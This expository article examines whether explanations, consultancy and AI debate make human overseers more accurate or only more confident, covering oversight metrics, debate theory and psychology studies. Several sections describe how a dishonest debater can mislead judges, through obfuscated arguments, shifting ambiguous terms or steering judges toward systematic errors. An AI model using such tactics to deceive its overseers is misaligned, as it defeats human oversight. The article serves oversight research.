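# Does arguing with an AI make human overseers more accurate or only more confident?

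## How accuracy, confidence and agreement are measured

Human oversight of an AI system often means that a person reads the system's answer and accepts or rejects it. This person is called the overseer or, in experiments on debate, the judge. The overseer might be a doctor reviewing a diagnosis proposed by software, or a crowd worker picking the better of two chatbot replies. Often the overseer cannot fully check the answer because they lack the expertise, the time, or access to the relevant documents. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise AI systems on such tasks, and much of it tries to help the overseer by having the AI give reasons, answer questions, or argue against another AI. Experiments can test whether these exchanges make people right more often, or only more confident and more inclined to agree, but the answer depends a good deal on what each experiment measures.

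Overseers do let errors through. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) mentions lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a large language model, the type of system behind chatbots, had made up. The overseer's verdict may also shape the AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare candidate responses to a prompt, and developers use the comparisons to build a reward model, which predicts what people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model rates highly. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) points out that people may prefer a response for its length, persuasiveness or agreement with their own views. Training then strengthens those features whether or not the response is correct.

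### The formats

Experiments differ in what the overseer gets besides the AI's answer. With bare advice, the overseer gets only the answer. A one-way explanation adds reasons that the overseer can read but not question. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) compared the two in an experiment on fake hotel reviews. One group saw only the AI's prediction that a review was fake or genuine, while the other also saw highlights on the words that most influenced the prediction. In a conversation, the overseer can ask questions and get replies. Contestation is a narrower kind of exchange in which the overseer objects to the answer and the AI must defend or revise it.

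Consultancy and debate come from work on AI safety. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for an answer that the experimenters have assigned, usually the right one in half the cases, and the judge may ask questions. In debate, two AIs or two people argue for opposing answers and a judge decides, in the hope that false claims are harder to defend against an opponent who is looking for flaws. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used three rounds in which the judge could question either side. Liu and colleagues had their judges read a finished exchange of six speeches about a detective story. The judges had not read the story, while the debaters had all of its evidence. Experimenters often build in this kind of information asymmetry to imitate the gap between a capable AI and the person checking it.

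### Verdicts

Accuracy is the share of the overseer's final decisions that are correct. The agreement rate is the share that match the AI's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Overreliance means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. A questionnaire about trust does not measure either behaviour, because a person can distrust an adviser and still follow the advice.

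A little algebra connects these quantities. Let *a* be the share of questions on which the AI is right, *h* the share of its right answers that the overseer accepts, and *f* the share of its wrong answers that the overseer accepts. When each question has two possible answers,

$$\text{accuracy} = a\,h + (1-a)(1-f), \qquad \text{agreement} = a\,h + (1-a)\,f.$$

Discrimination is how well the overseer's judgments separate right AI answers from wrong ones. Its simplest measure is the gap *h* − *f*, which is zero for someone who accepts every answer or accepts answers at random.

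Accuracy can therefore rise with no gain in discrimination. Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time and an explanation makes people accept ten percentage points more of its advice, right and wrong alike. They gain 7 points of accuracy where the AI is right and lose 3 where it is wrong, a net gain of 4, though they are no better at spotting errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a roughly similar result. Written explanations raised "appropriate reliance" (following right advice and overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, and how much explanations moved people towards the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against taking the gain as evidence of discrimination.

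### What the person thought first

A high agreement rate may only mean that the overseer would have given the same answer anyway. To check this, experimenters ask for an answer before the AI's advice appears and again afterwards. This two-step design is now standard. Raees and Papangelis (2026) found it in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. The first answer lets experimenters calculate the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the AI's answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports the switch fraction, the agreement rate, and accuracy in cases of initial disagreement. The switch fraction alone does not show whether people switched when they should have.

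For that, Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures. Relative self-reliance covers the cases in which the person was first right and the AI wrong:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases in which the person kept the right answer}}{\text{cases in which the person was first right and the AI wrong}}.$$

If a person starts with the right answer on 20 questions that the AI gets wrong, and keeps it on 15 of them, their relative self-reliance is 0.75. Relative AI reliance is the share of questions on which the person switched to the right answer, out of those where the person was first wrong and the AI was right. Both measures exclude questions on which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell which of the two the person relied on.

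Relative self-reliance is easy to misread on its own, because someone who never changes an answer scores a perfect 1. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) states the condition that when person and AI disagree, the final decision should follow the person more often if the AI is wrong than if it is right. On a two-way choice, this holds exactly when relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance add up to more than 1. In the hotel-review experiment, people who got bare advice had a relative self-reliance of 72%, which Schemmer and colleagues took as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. But their relative AI reliance was 30%, so they also kept their own answer about 70% of the time when it was wrong. That looks much more like stubbornness than an ability to tell right advice from wrong. With highlighted words, people kept their own answer 69% of the time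 when it was right and 61% when it was wrong, a gap of about eight points, compared with between one and two for bare advice.

Studies also count overreliance in different ways, and their rates can be compared only when they use comparable denominators. The older convention, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, counts every case in which both the AI and the person's final answer were wrong, even if the person had already made the same mistake alone. Schemmer and colleagues' measures exclude these repeated mistakes. Raees and Papangelis's own formula divides harmful switches by all initial disagreements, including those where the AI was right, so a more accurate AI would lower the rate even if people accepted its errors just as readily.

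These measures assume one question with one right answer and a single moment of decision. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that each of these assumptions fits conversation with a language model poorly. The model may give arguments for both options and recommend neither, or a user may accept its reasoning but reject its recommendation. Its influence can also build up over several turns, long before there is an answer to accept. Experiments mostly avoid these problems by using only questions with known answers and recording the person's choice before and after the exchange, which leaves out much of how people use chatbots.

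### Confidence

Mean confidence is the average of what overseers state, and a rise in it is good or bad news only in relation to accuracy. Calibration is how closely the two match: of the answers to which a calibrated person gives 80%, about 80% are right. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number. If *p* is the stated probability that an AI answer is right, and *y* is 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, then over *N* answers

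$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(p_t-y_t)^2.$$

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and anyone who always states 50% gets 0.25.

Weather forecasters have long split this score into parts, by a method that Murphy published in 1973 and that Siegert re-derives in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*. Sort the answers into *K* groups by stated probability. Group *k* contains *n<sub>k</sub>* answers with stated probability *P<sub>k</sub>*, of which a share *r<sub>k</sub>* turn out right, and *r* is the share right overall. Then

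$$B = \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{N}(r_k-P_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{N}(r_k-r)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{r(1-r)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Miscalibration is the squared difference between the probability people state and how often answers given that probability are right. Forecasters confusingly call this term "reliability", though a high value is bad. Resolution measures discrimination, and is large when the answers people rate highly are right more often than the ones they rate low. Uncertainty depends only on the set of answers, not on the overseer. Because people state many different values, researchers must pool them into bins. The split between the three terms then depends somewhat on the bins, and the estimates are rough when each bin has few judgments.

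Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, of which 70 are right. One overseer accepts them all and gives each a 70% chance of being right. After hearing explanations, the overseer still accepts them all but now gives each a 90% chance. A second overseer accepts 70 answers, giving each a 90% chance of being right, and rejects the other 30, giving each a 23% chance. Of the 70 right answers, 63 are among those the second overseer accepts and 7 are among those rejected.

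| | Accepts all at 70% | Accepts all at 90% | Sorts the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | 86% |
| Agreement rate | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Wrong AI answers accepted | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Mean stated probability that the AI is right | 70% | 90% | 70% |
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0.04 | about 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0 | 0.093 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.117 |

In this example, the explanations did not improve accuracy but raised confidence by 20 points, and the Brier score worsened to what a person would get by stating 50% every time. The overseer who sorts good answers from bad is right on 86 answers, accepting 63 good ones and rejecting 23 bad ones. Mean stated probability does not distinguish this overseer from the one who accepts every answer with a stated probability of 70%. Calibration doesn't either, because it is close to perfect for both.

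Confidence ratings can also discriminate well between right and wrong answers while being poorly calibrated. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) gives the example of someone who states 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. The ratings separate right from wrong perfectly, but the person is still wildly overconfident. Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. Zhu and Ebert note that, for weather forecasts, a statistical correction can fix calibration after the fact but cannot improve resolution. Similarly, someone who knows that an overseer's 90% ratings usually correspond to about 70% accuracy can relabel them as 70%, but if a hundred answers all have the same rating, relabelling cannot show which 30 are wrong. The same applies to an AI's confidence in its own answers, and *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse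 Tasks* (2026) found datasets on which the AI's confidence had a similar distribution for right and wrong predictions.

How the Brier score splits also depends on whether the probability refers to the AI's answer or to the overseer's own final verdict, which is what many experiments ask about. The score itself is the same either way, because a 23% chance that the AI is right is a 77% chance that rejecting its answer is right. But when the sorting overseer's ratings count as confidence in the verdicts, resolution falls from 0.093 to about 0.004. This overseer separates the AI's good answers from its bad ones well, yet is barely more confident in correct verdicts than in mistaken ones. Psychologists call the ability to tell one's own correct verdicts from mistaken ones metacognitive sensitivity. It differs from discrimination between AI answers, though papers use similar words for both.

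### Compared with what

Suppose a person scores 55% alone and 68% with the help of an AI that scores 70%. The help adds 13 points to the person's score, but the person would score 2 points higher still through simple deference, which means accepting whatever the AI answers. Many researchers therefore look for complementary performance, in which person and AI together beat both the person alone and the AI alone. Schemmer and colleagues make this their test of appropriate reliance. The test is demanding, but *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) raises the question of why a superhuman AI should not be left to work independently, and there is no good answer without complementary performance.

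Experimenters partly set the deference baseline, the score a person would get by always accepting the AI's advice, because they choose which cases to show. The hotel-review AI was right on 86% of reviews in general, but Schemmer and colleagues selected reviews so that it was right on exactly half, which put the baseline at 50%. Their participants scored 54% to 56% both before and after seeing the advice, so they were more accurate than the AI on these reviews but no more accurate with its advice than without it.

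In consultancy the adviser is right half the time by design, so a judge who always believes it gets 50%. This makes consultancy hard for the judge and a fairly easy baseline for debate to beat. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) calculates each judge's consultancy accuracy as the plain average of accuracy with a correct adviser and accuracy with an incorrect one. It notes that results with a correct adviser were quite similar to debate, so consultancy does worse mainly when the adviser is incorrect.

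Rahman and colleagues' results can be used to estimate how much the adviser's accuracy matters. Their judges reached 70.1% accuracy after debate and 60.0% after consultancy, a difference of ten points. Before the debates, the judges' own first answers were right 63.2% of the time, so debate improved on unaided judgment by about seven points. The counts for consultancy imply that judges were right in about 84% of sessions with a correct adviser and 37% with an incorrect one. If the adviser were right 70% of the time instead of 50%, and judges reacted to each kind as before, consultancy would also yield about 70%. This is arithmetic, not a prediction, because judges would probably react somewhat differently to a more dependable adviser. Still, debate's lead over consultancy is mostly evidence about protection from a misleading adviser. It doesn't establish whether debate would beat an ordinary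 AI that is usually right.

Scores can also account for time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used a scoring rule that penalized judges for each additional turn. Judges were right in 74% of human consultancies, 78% of AI debates, 80% of AI consultancies and 84% of human debates. Under that rule, only in human debates did the average judge score higher than they would have by flipping a coin at the start.

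### When a confidence rating is not a probability

Calibration and the Brier score assume that stated confidence is a probability, but a very common question does not elicit one. The overseer picks one of two answers and then rates, from 0 to 100, "how confident are you?" A person who has no idea will naturally put something near 0, even though a guess between two answers has a 50% chance of being right. Read as a probability, a rating of 0 would mean the person was certain their own answer was wrong, in which case they would have picked the other one.

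Reading the ratings literally as probabilities distorts the results greatly. Someone who guesses throughout and reports 0 gets a Brier score of 0.5, twice as bad as the 0.25 they would get if 0 were read as a 50% chance of being right. Someone who reports 50, meaning halfway between guessing and certainty, and is right 75% of the time appears badly underconfident. The obvious fix is to convert a rating *c* into the probability ½ + *c*/200, which makes the second person perfectly calibrated. But the conversion also turns a rating of 80 into 90%, so a person who is right 80% of the time at that rating goes from calibrated to overconfident. It also assumes that people spread their feelings of confidence evenly over the scale, which they may not do.

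Rahman and colleagues asked judges for a true-or-false verdict and a confidence rating from 0 to 100, and classed initial ratings of 0 to 40 as low confidence. If the ratings were probabilities of being right, none should have been below 50, because a judge who thought a verdict less than 50% likely to be right would have chosen the other one. The Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so debate looks slightly informative and consultancy looks worse than no information. Neither conclusion is safe, though, because some judges may have meant "not sure" by a 30. The ranking of the two formats is more reliable than the scores themselves, but it too could change if the formats led people to use the scale differently.

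The same ambiguity arises in experiments with AI models as judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) has AI judges choose between two statements and give a confidence from 0 to 100. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) removes the ambiguity by requiring a number between 0.50 and 1.00 for each verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". Asking how likely it is that a given statement is true would also remove it, since someone with no idea would naturally answer 50. Liu and colleagues and Schemmer and colleagues used seven-point ratings. These can show whether confidence rose and whether more confident judges were right more often, but converting a 6 out of 7 into a probability requires guessing what the person meant.

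## Why argument could help a judge, and when it should not

An overseer who cannot check an answer can still listen to an argument about it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems this way. Two AIs debate, a human judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie" in such a debate. If that holds, training both AIs to win should make both honest. Irving and colleagues said that whether it holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

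Debate was proposed mainly as a training method. After training, the AI can answer questions without a debate. For the theory to work, judges' verdicts therefore only have to favour the truth on average over many debates, which is less than a judge would want from a single debate. If verdicts don't track the truth, debate fails both as a training method and as a help to the individual judge.

### How a short debate can settle a long question

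Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. One AI recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects to Bali because the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither has mentioned beaches or prices, but if both AIs are skilled debaters, each has picked the line of argument most likely to win, so the result is evidence of how the other arguments would have gone. Similarly, a novice at the board game Go cannot judge a master's move, but can count the score after two masters have played to the end.

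The idea is easier to make precise when questions have exact answers. Suppose an AI states how many prime numbers there are below a billion and how many are in each half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent names that half. The first AI then splits that half and gives a count for each part. After about 30 splits, the two disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test.

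To generalise this, let *H* be the judge's verdict, *q* the statement in question, *x* an argument for it and *y* a reply. A statement passes under the following conditions:

$$\underbrace{H(q)}_{\text{judge alone}} \qquad \underbrace{\exists x\; H(q,x)}_{\text{one adviser}} \qquad \underbrace{\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)}_{\text{adviser and opponent}}$$

A single adviser can get a statement accepted with any argument that convinces the judge, but when an opponent can respond, the argument must convince the judge whatever the reply. Irving and colleagues proved that, given a long enough exchange, a judge limited to fairly quick computations can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. The same judge checking one adviser's proof can decide only problems in NP, a class that researchers believe is much smaller.

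In this proof, the judge has limited ability but never makes a mistake, and the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues listed both assumptions as simplifications. The judge in their experiment was a program, not a human, and it recognised handwritten digits from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing them and the liar had to name a false digit at the start. When the liar could change which digit it claimed during the debate, the judge was right only 74.4% of the time.

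A year later, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) asked whether people are good enough judges. They suggested that debate helps judges who correct a bias once a debater points it out, but makes judges less accurate if they welcome arguments that flatter the bias. Debate might therefore work above some threshold of judging ability and fail below it, though they offered this only as an intuition and did not know whether people are above the threshold. They asked social scientists to find out with human debaters, since AI in 2019 could not hold such a debate in ordinary language.

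### An argument as evidence

An argument should move a judge only as far as convincing cases are likelier for true answers than for false ones. Bayes' rule gives the exact amount. Write *C* for "someone has made a convincing case for this answer". Then

$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid C)}{P(\text{false}\mid C)} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(C\mid \text{true})}{P(C\mid \text{false})}.$$

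Suppose a judge starts out thinking an answer is 50% likely to be true, or odds of 1 to 1, and assumes that convincing cases exist for 90% of true answers and 30% of false ones. A convincing case is then three times as likely to exist for a true answer as for a false one, so hearing one should move the judge to odds of 3 to 1, or 75%.

Now suppose the adviser is skilled enough to make a convincing case for 90% of false answers as well. The ratio falls to 1, so the judge should stay at 50%. But the judge hears the same sort of argument as before, and a judge who still assumes the 30% figure will move to 75% again, with all 25 points of added confidence being error. On the answers that come with a convincing case, the judge's Brier score worsens from 0.25 to 0.31, so they would have done better to ignore the argument.

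An opponent can restore some of the lost information. Suppose the opponent defeats 60% of the convincing cases for false answers and, through bad luck or trickery, 10% of those for true answers. The share of answers with a convincing case then falls from 90% to 81% for true answers and from 90% to 36% for false ones. A convincing case is now 2.25 times as likely to survive for a true answer as for a false one, so a judge who started at 50% and sees a surviving case can be about 69% confident that the answer is true.

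| | Few false answers have a convincing case | Adviser can argue for almost anything | Same adviser, with an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers with a convincing case at the end | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| False answers with a convincing case at the end | 30% | 90% | 36% |
| Chance that an answer with such a case is true | 75% | 50% | 69% |
| Accuracy of a judge who accepts exactly these answers | 80% | 50% | 72.5% |
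| Agreement rate | 60% | 90% | 58.5% |

The judge agrees most often and is least accurate when the adviser is skilled. Adding an opponent lowers agreement by about 30 points and raises accuracy by more than 20, but accuracy remains lower than it was when false answers were hard to defend.

The opponent helps here only because it defeats false cases more often than true ones. If it defeated 60% of both, the judge's confidence in an answer whose case survived should return to 50%. If it defeated 60% of the true cases and 10% of the false ones, a surviving case would be evidence against the answer, and the judge's confidence should drop to 31%.

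A judge cannot tell from a single exchange how often convincing arguments turn out to be wrong. They need a record of past cases, and a record from dealing with people may not carry over to an AI. Training that rewards persuasiveness can also raise the share of false answers that come with a convincing case. Irving and colleagues admitted that training an AI to be as convincing as possible sounds much like training it to deceive, and they relied on the opposing debater to prevent deception. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike and colleagues (2018) asked whether people could still judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

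### What the opponent needs

The opponent must know something the judge does not if it is to defeat false cases without also defeating true ones. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal experimented with AI judges and found that a critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The opponent also has to be about as capable as the adviser, or the adviser may tell lies that the opponent cannot refute. Irving and colleagues propose to ensure this by having an AI debate a copy of itself.

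The judge must then be able to recognise a good rebuttal. A rebuttal is informative only if judges find rebuttals of false claims more convincing than rebuttals of true ones, which requires something the judge can check. If two people saw how a coin landed and a third did not, a debate between the two will not help the third learn the result. In a game that Irving and colleagues tried informally, two people argued before a judge over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel. The honest player could usually narrow the dispute to a pixel that exposed the lie.

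For debate to help, a bad argument must also have a good rebuttal. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* states the assumption that if an argument is bad, there is an explanation of why it is bad, and that the same holds for bad explanations. That is plausible, but the explanation may still use ideas that the judge cannot follow or premises that the judge rejects. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, people's tendency to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. An opponent might refute a popular falsehood using a premise that both AIs know to be true, and still lose because the judge doesn't believe the premise.

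A debate can also fail simply because the judge misunderstands the question. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate between two experts on a question in theoretical computer science. The layperson judging it picked the liar after misunderstanding the question. The honest expert could easily have cleared this up, but did not know what the judge was thinking. In their next attempt, they let a judge ask questions throughout.

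### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

An opponent may know that a conclusion is false and still be unable to find the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem in *Debate update* (2020), when they tested debate on physics questions with human judges and debaters. They found remedies for several other tricks. For example, some debaters used an ambiguous phrase early on and chose its meaning later, once they saw which one suited them. To counter this, Barnes and Christiano let the opponent question a copy of the debater that had not seen the debate after that point, so that shifting meanings would show up as contradictions. They had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a few flawed steps that neither side can locate.

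Their simplest illustration concerns RSA-2048, a very large number that a quick test shows is not prime, but whose factors nobody can find. A dishonest debater who maintains that it is prime picks a number *X* and claims separately that no prime factor lies below *X* and that none lies above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but cannot tell which, because anyone who could reliably tell would be able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would fool a judge in practice, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. The honest debater had no similar way to expose the dishonest arguments about physics.

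A debater can build one of these arguments without knowing where the flaw is. The debater picks a related claim that is probably true if their answer is right, and about as likely true as false if the answer is wrong. They argue that the claim is true and that it supports the answer, then repeat the process to defend the new claim. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost any conclusion.

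Checking a few steps of a long argument hardly helps a judge if only one step is flawed. Suppose a dishonest argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, and the debate has time to examine only ten steps, picked at random. The judge will find no flaw in any of the honest arguments and none in 99% of the dishonest ones. Ten clean steps should therefore raise the judge's confidence that the argument is honest from 50% to only 50.3%. An inexperienced judge may well feel much more confident than that.

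Honest arguments can be just as long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano found that for the honest side to win, judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step, which the researchers thought was probably too much to ask. An expert's real reason for a belief may be an intuition built on many past cases, and a version that a layperson can check step by step may be far longer. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only for arguments short enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. They thought many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind.

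### Estimating where the flaw might be

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) responded by giving the opponent an easier job. One AI, the prover, states an answer and breaks the argument for it into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only gives each subclaim a probability of being true and does not have to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down in turn. The prover earns points in proportion to the estimator's error, but only if it got the direction right. The error is measured against a human judgment in the last round and against the estimator's next set of probabilities in earlier rounds.

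Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to at most one percentage point, so the prover gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw it cannot find itself.

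This protects the judge against false arguments, but the estimator can also defeat some true ones by casting a little doubt on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee the honest prover a win only if the argument is stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most *ρε*. In their example, two-thirds of published studies support a drug. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be mistaken before the majority disappeared, so *ρ* is 4. If ten steps must all hold, *ρ* is 10. Training gets harder as *ρ* grows, because the number of debates needed for a useful signal rises roughly as *ρ* to the power of the number of levels. With three levels, that is on the order of 64 debates for the drug and 1,000 for the ten-step chain.

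If no stable argument is available, the rules favour the estimator and a true answer may lose. This only makes the method less useful, because an honest estimator still wins on average against false arguments, using not much more computation than the prover. Mathematical proofs are an obvious difficulty because a single bad step ruins them, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check those parts of an argument. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the definition of the stability condition that had affected the main theorem.

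The theorem covers averages over many questions, so it does not guarantee that a judge can tell who is right in each debate. It also assumes that the human's judgment in the last round is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the remaining problems.

### Errors that judges share

Careless mistakes may do little harm to training because they help the honest side about as often as the dishonest one. But a debater can learn to steer towards a systematic error, which the judge makes every time a certain kind of claim comes up. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, considers a judge who is wrong on at most a small share of questions, without anyone knowing which ones. Even if that share is only 1%, a dishonest debater who can choose where the argument ends up may bring the judge to those questions again and again. Irving sketches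 a debate in which the side attacking a claim can tamper with some of the human judge's answers, so an argument that survives cannot depend on only a few of them.

According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata show in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. The older theory assumed that the judge does not err, so it does not rule this out. Forcing debaters down to a simple, checkable claim does not help if the judge reliably gets that claim wrong.

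The case for juries goes back to Condorcet's theorem about majority votes. As Irving and Askell noted, majority voting can make judgments worse as well as better. If 11 jurors decide independently, the majority is right about 92% of the time when each juror is right 70% of the time, but only about 25% of the time when each is right 40% of the time. Jurors who average 70% over all questions may still be right only 40% of the time on the questions a dishonest debater picks, and adding more jurors like them would then make the majority less accurate on those questions. Diversity helps to the extent that jurors with different blind spots leave fewer questions on which most of them are wrong.

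Jurors can be more alike than they seem. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested juries of AI models and found that even juries mixing models from different developers gained less than they would have if their errors had been independent. People may differ from one another more than these models do, or they may share misconceptions. Voudouris, Witte and Akata leave open whether jurors should deliberate, how much weight their confidence should get, and whether juries should mix people with AIs. In the first tests, weighting votes by confidence helped human judges but did not reliably help AI judges.

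### The assumptions about people

Some of these conditions concern the debaters, and researchers can study them without human judges, by testing whether one AI finds another's mistakes or proving what follows if an argument is stable. Other conditions concern the judges, who would have to discount a persuasive case when a skilled adviser could have made one for the opposite answer. They would also have to accept sound rebuttals, even of things they already believe, and resist clever unsound ones. Their remaining errors would have to be rare even on the questions a dishonest debater would choose, or differ enough between people for a jury to outvote them. Irving wants such assumptions to be plausible in advance, testable by experiment and useful in a proof.

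Experimenters can score judges only on questions whose answers they know, but debate is meant to help supervise AI on questions whose answers nobody knows. So it also matters whether someone who judges well in one field judges well in another, which Irving and Askell list as an open question. They also say that in a fair test, false answers must be plausible, the debaters must know more than the judge, and a full proof must be too long to fit within the debate. Debaters who lie must also not give themselves away by hesitating, since people hesitate when they lie but an AI might not.

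The most demanding requirement is that the debaters be skilled. In the original proposal, neither AI has to lie, since both may defend the same answer. Experimenters usually assign one side a false answer to test whether the honest side wins. But if the person or AI defending the false answer has had little practice, the honest side may win only because its opponent is not yet very good at lying.

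## Psychology experiments on explaining and discussing, without AI

Psychologists studied how explaining and arguing affect people's beliefs long before anyone proposed AI debate. Their experiments are relevant to what judges in a debate must do, such as notice a gap in an argument or give up a wrong answer when someone shows why it is wrong. The results seem to contradict one another at first. Explaining made people less sure of themselves in some experiments and surer in others. Discussion nearly tripled the share of right answers in one study but raised only confidence in another.

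### Explaining how a device works

Many people think they understand how everyday objects such as zippers work until they have to explain them. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) called this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood how 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, worked. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, trying to show how each step caused the next. After that, they answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. People rated their understanding lower after writing explanations than before. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of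 the trees*, found the illusion again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 participants.

Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimate their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as capital cities, stories such as film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. General overconfidence would inflate ratings for all of these, so something about mechanisms must explain the difference.

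Part of the reason may be that people can easily check what they know about facts and procedures. Someone asked for the capital of Peru either thinks of a name or doesn't, and someone who has cooked pasta has been through every step. But few people have ever had to describe the inside of a lock. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) adds that people may notice a device's visible parts and overlook the hidden ones, or mistake knowing what it does for knowing how it does it. Ordinary language encourages the second mistake. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone pairing a phone with a speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves. People may also confuse knowing something with being able to look it up, and *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*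 suggests that search engines and AI could make this worse. Researchers have since used the illusion to help explain overreliance on AI.

The usual account is that ratings fall because explaining something shows people the gaps in their knowledge of it. To test this, Meyers and colleagues had 240 people rate their understanding of six devices, explain one, and rate all six again. Ratings fell for the explained device, but also for the other five. Rating twice could have caused some of the drop, because people tend to give higher ratings the first time. Two further experiments therefore included a control group that copied out a text instead of explaining anything. Explaining still lowered people's ratings of unrelated things. After trying to explain a zipper, for example, they reported knowing less about how snow forms.

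Such a general drop can correct overconfidence, but it does not show people which things they understand. It may still change whom they listen to. Meyers and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people tried to explain how trade with China affects the American economy and then learned what others thought. They revised their opinions more when a view came from economists than when the same view came from members of the public. People who had tried to explain how a helicopter takes off showed the same difference, but people who had not tried to explain anything did not. Failing to explain something apparently makes people more willing to defer to experts, which improves their answers only when the experts are right.

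### Explaining a policy

*Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013) examined whether people who discover how little they understand a policy also hold milder opinions about it. In the study, 198 Americans recruited online rated their understanding of six policies, including a national flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. Each person then explained how two of the policies worked. Average self-rated understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale.

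Fernbach and colleagues measured extremity as the distance of a person's opinion from the middle of the scale, so extremity could range from 0 to 3. Among the 87 people who gave opinions both before and after explaining, average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28. They might have toned down their second answer only because a poor explanation had embarrassed them, so the other 111 people gave their opinions only after explaining. That group averaged 1.19, which was also below the first group's initial 1.41.

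In a second experiment, 47 people explained how policies worked and 65 listed reasons for their own positions. After explaining, people rated their own understanding lower and took less extreme positions. Listing reasons lowered these ratings only slightly, mainly among people who could not think of any reason, and did not change how extreme their positions were. Fernbach and colleagues suggested that people can give reasons without knowing much, because reasons can draw on values, hearsay and general principles. In a third experiment, 92 people received a 20-cent bonus that they could keep or donate to an advocacy group. Among those with the strongest opinions, people who had explained a policy were less likely to donate than people who had listed reasons.

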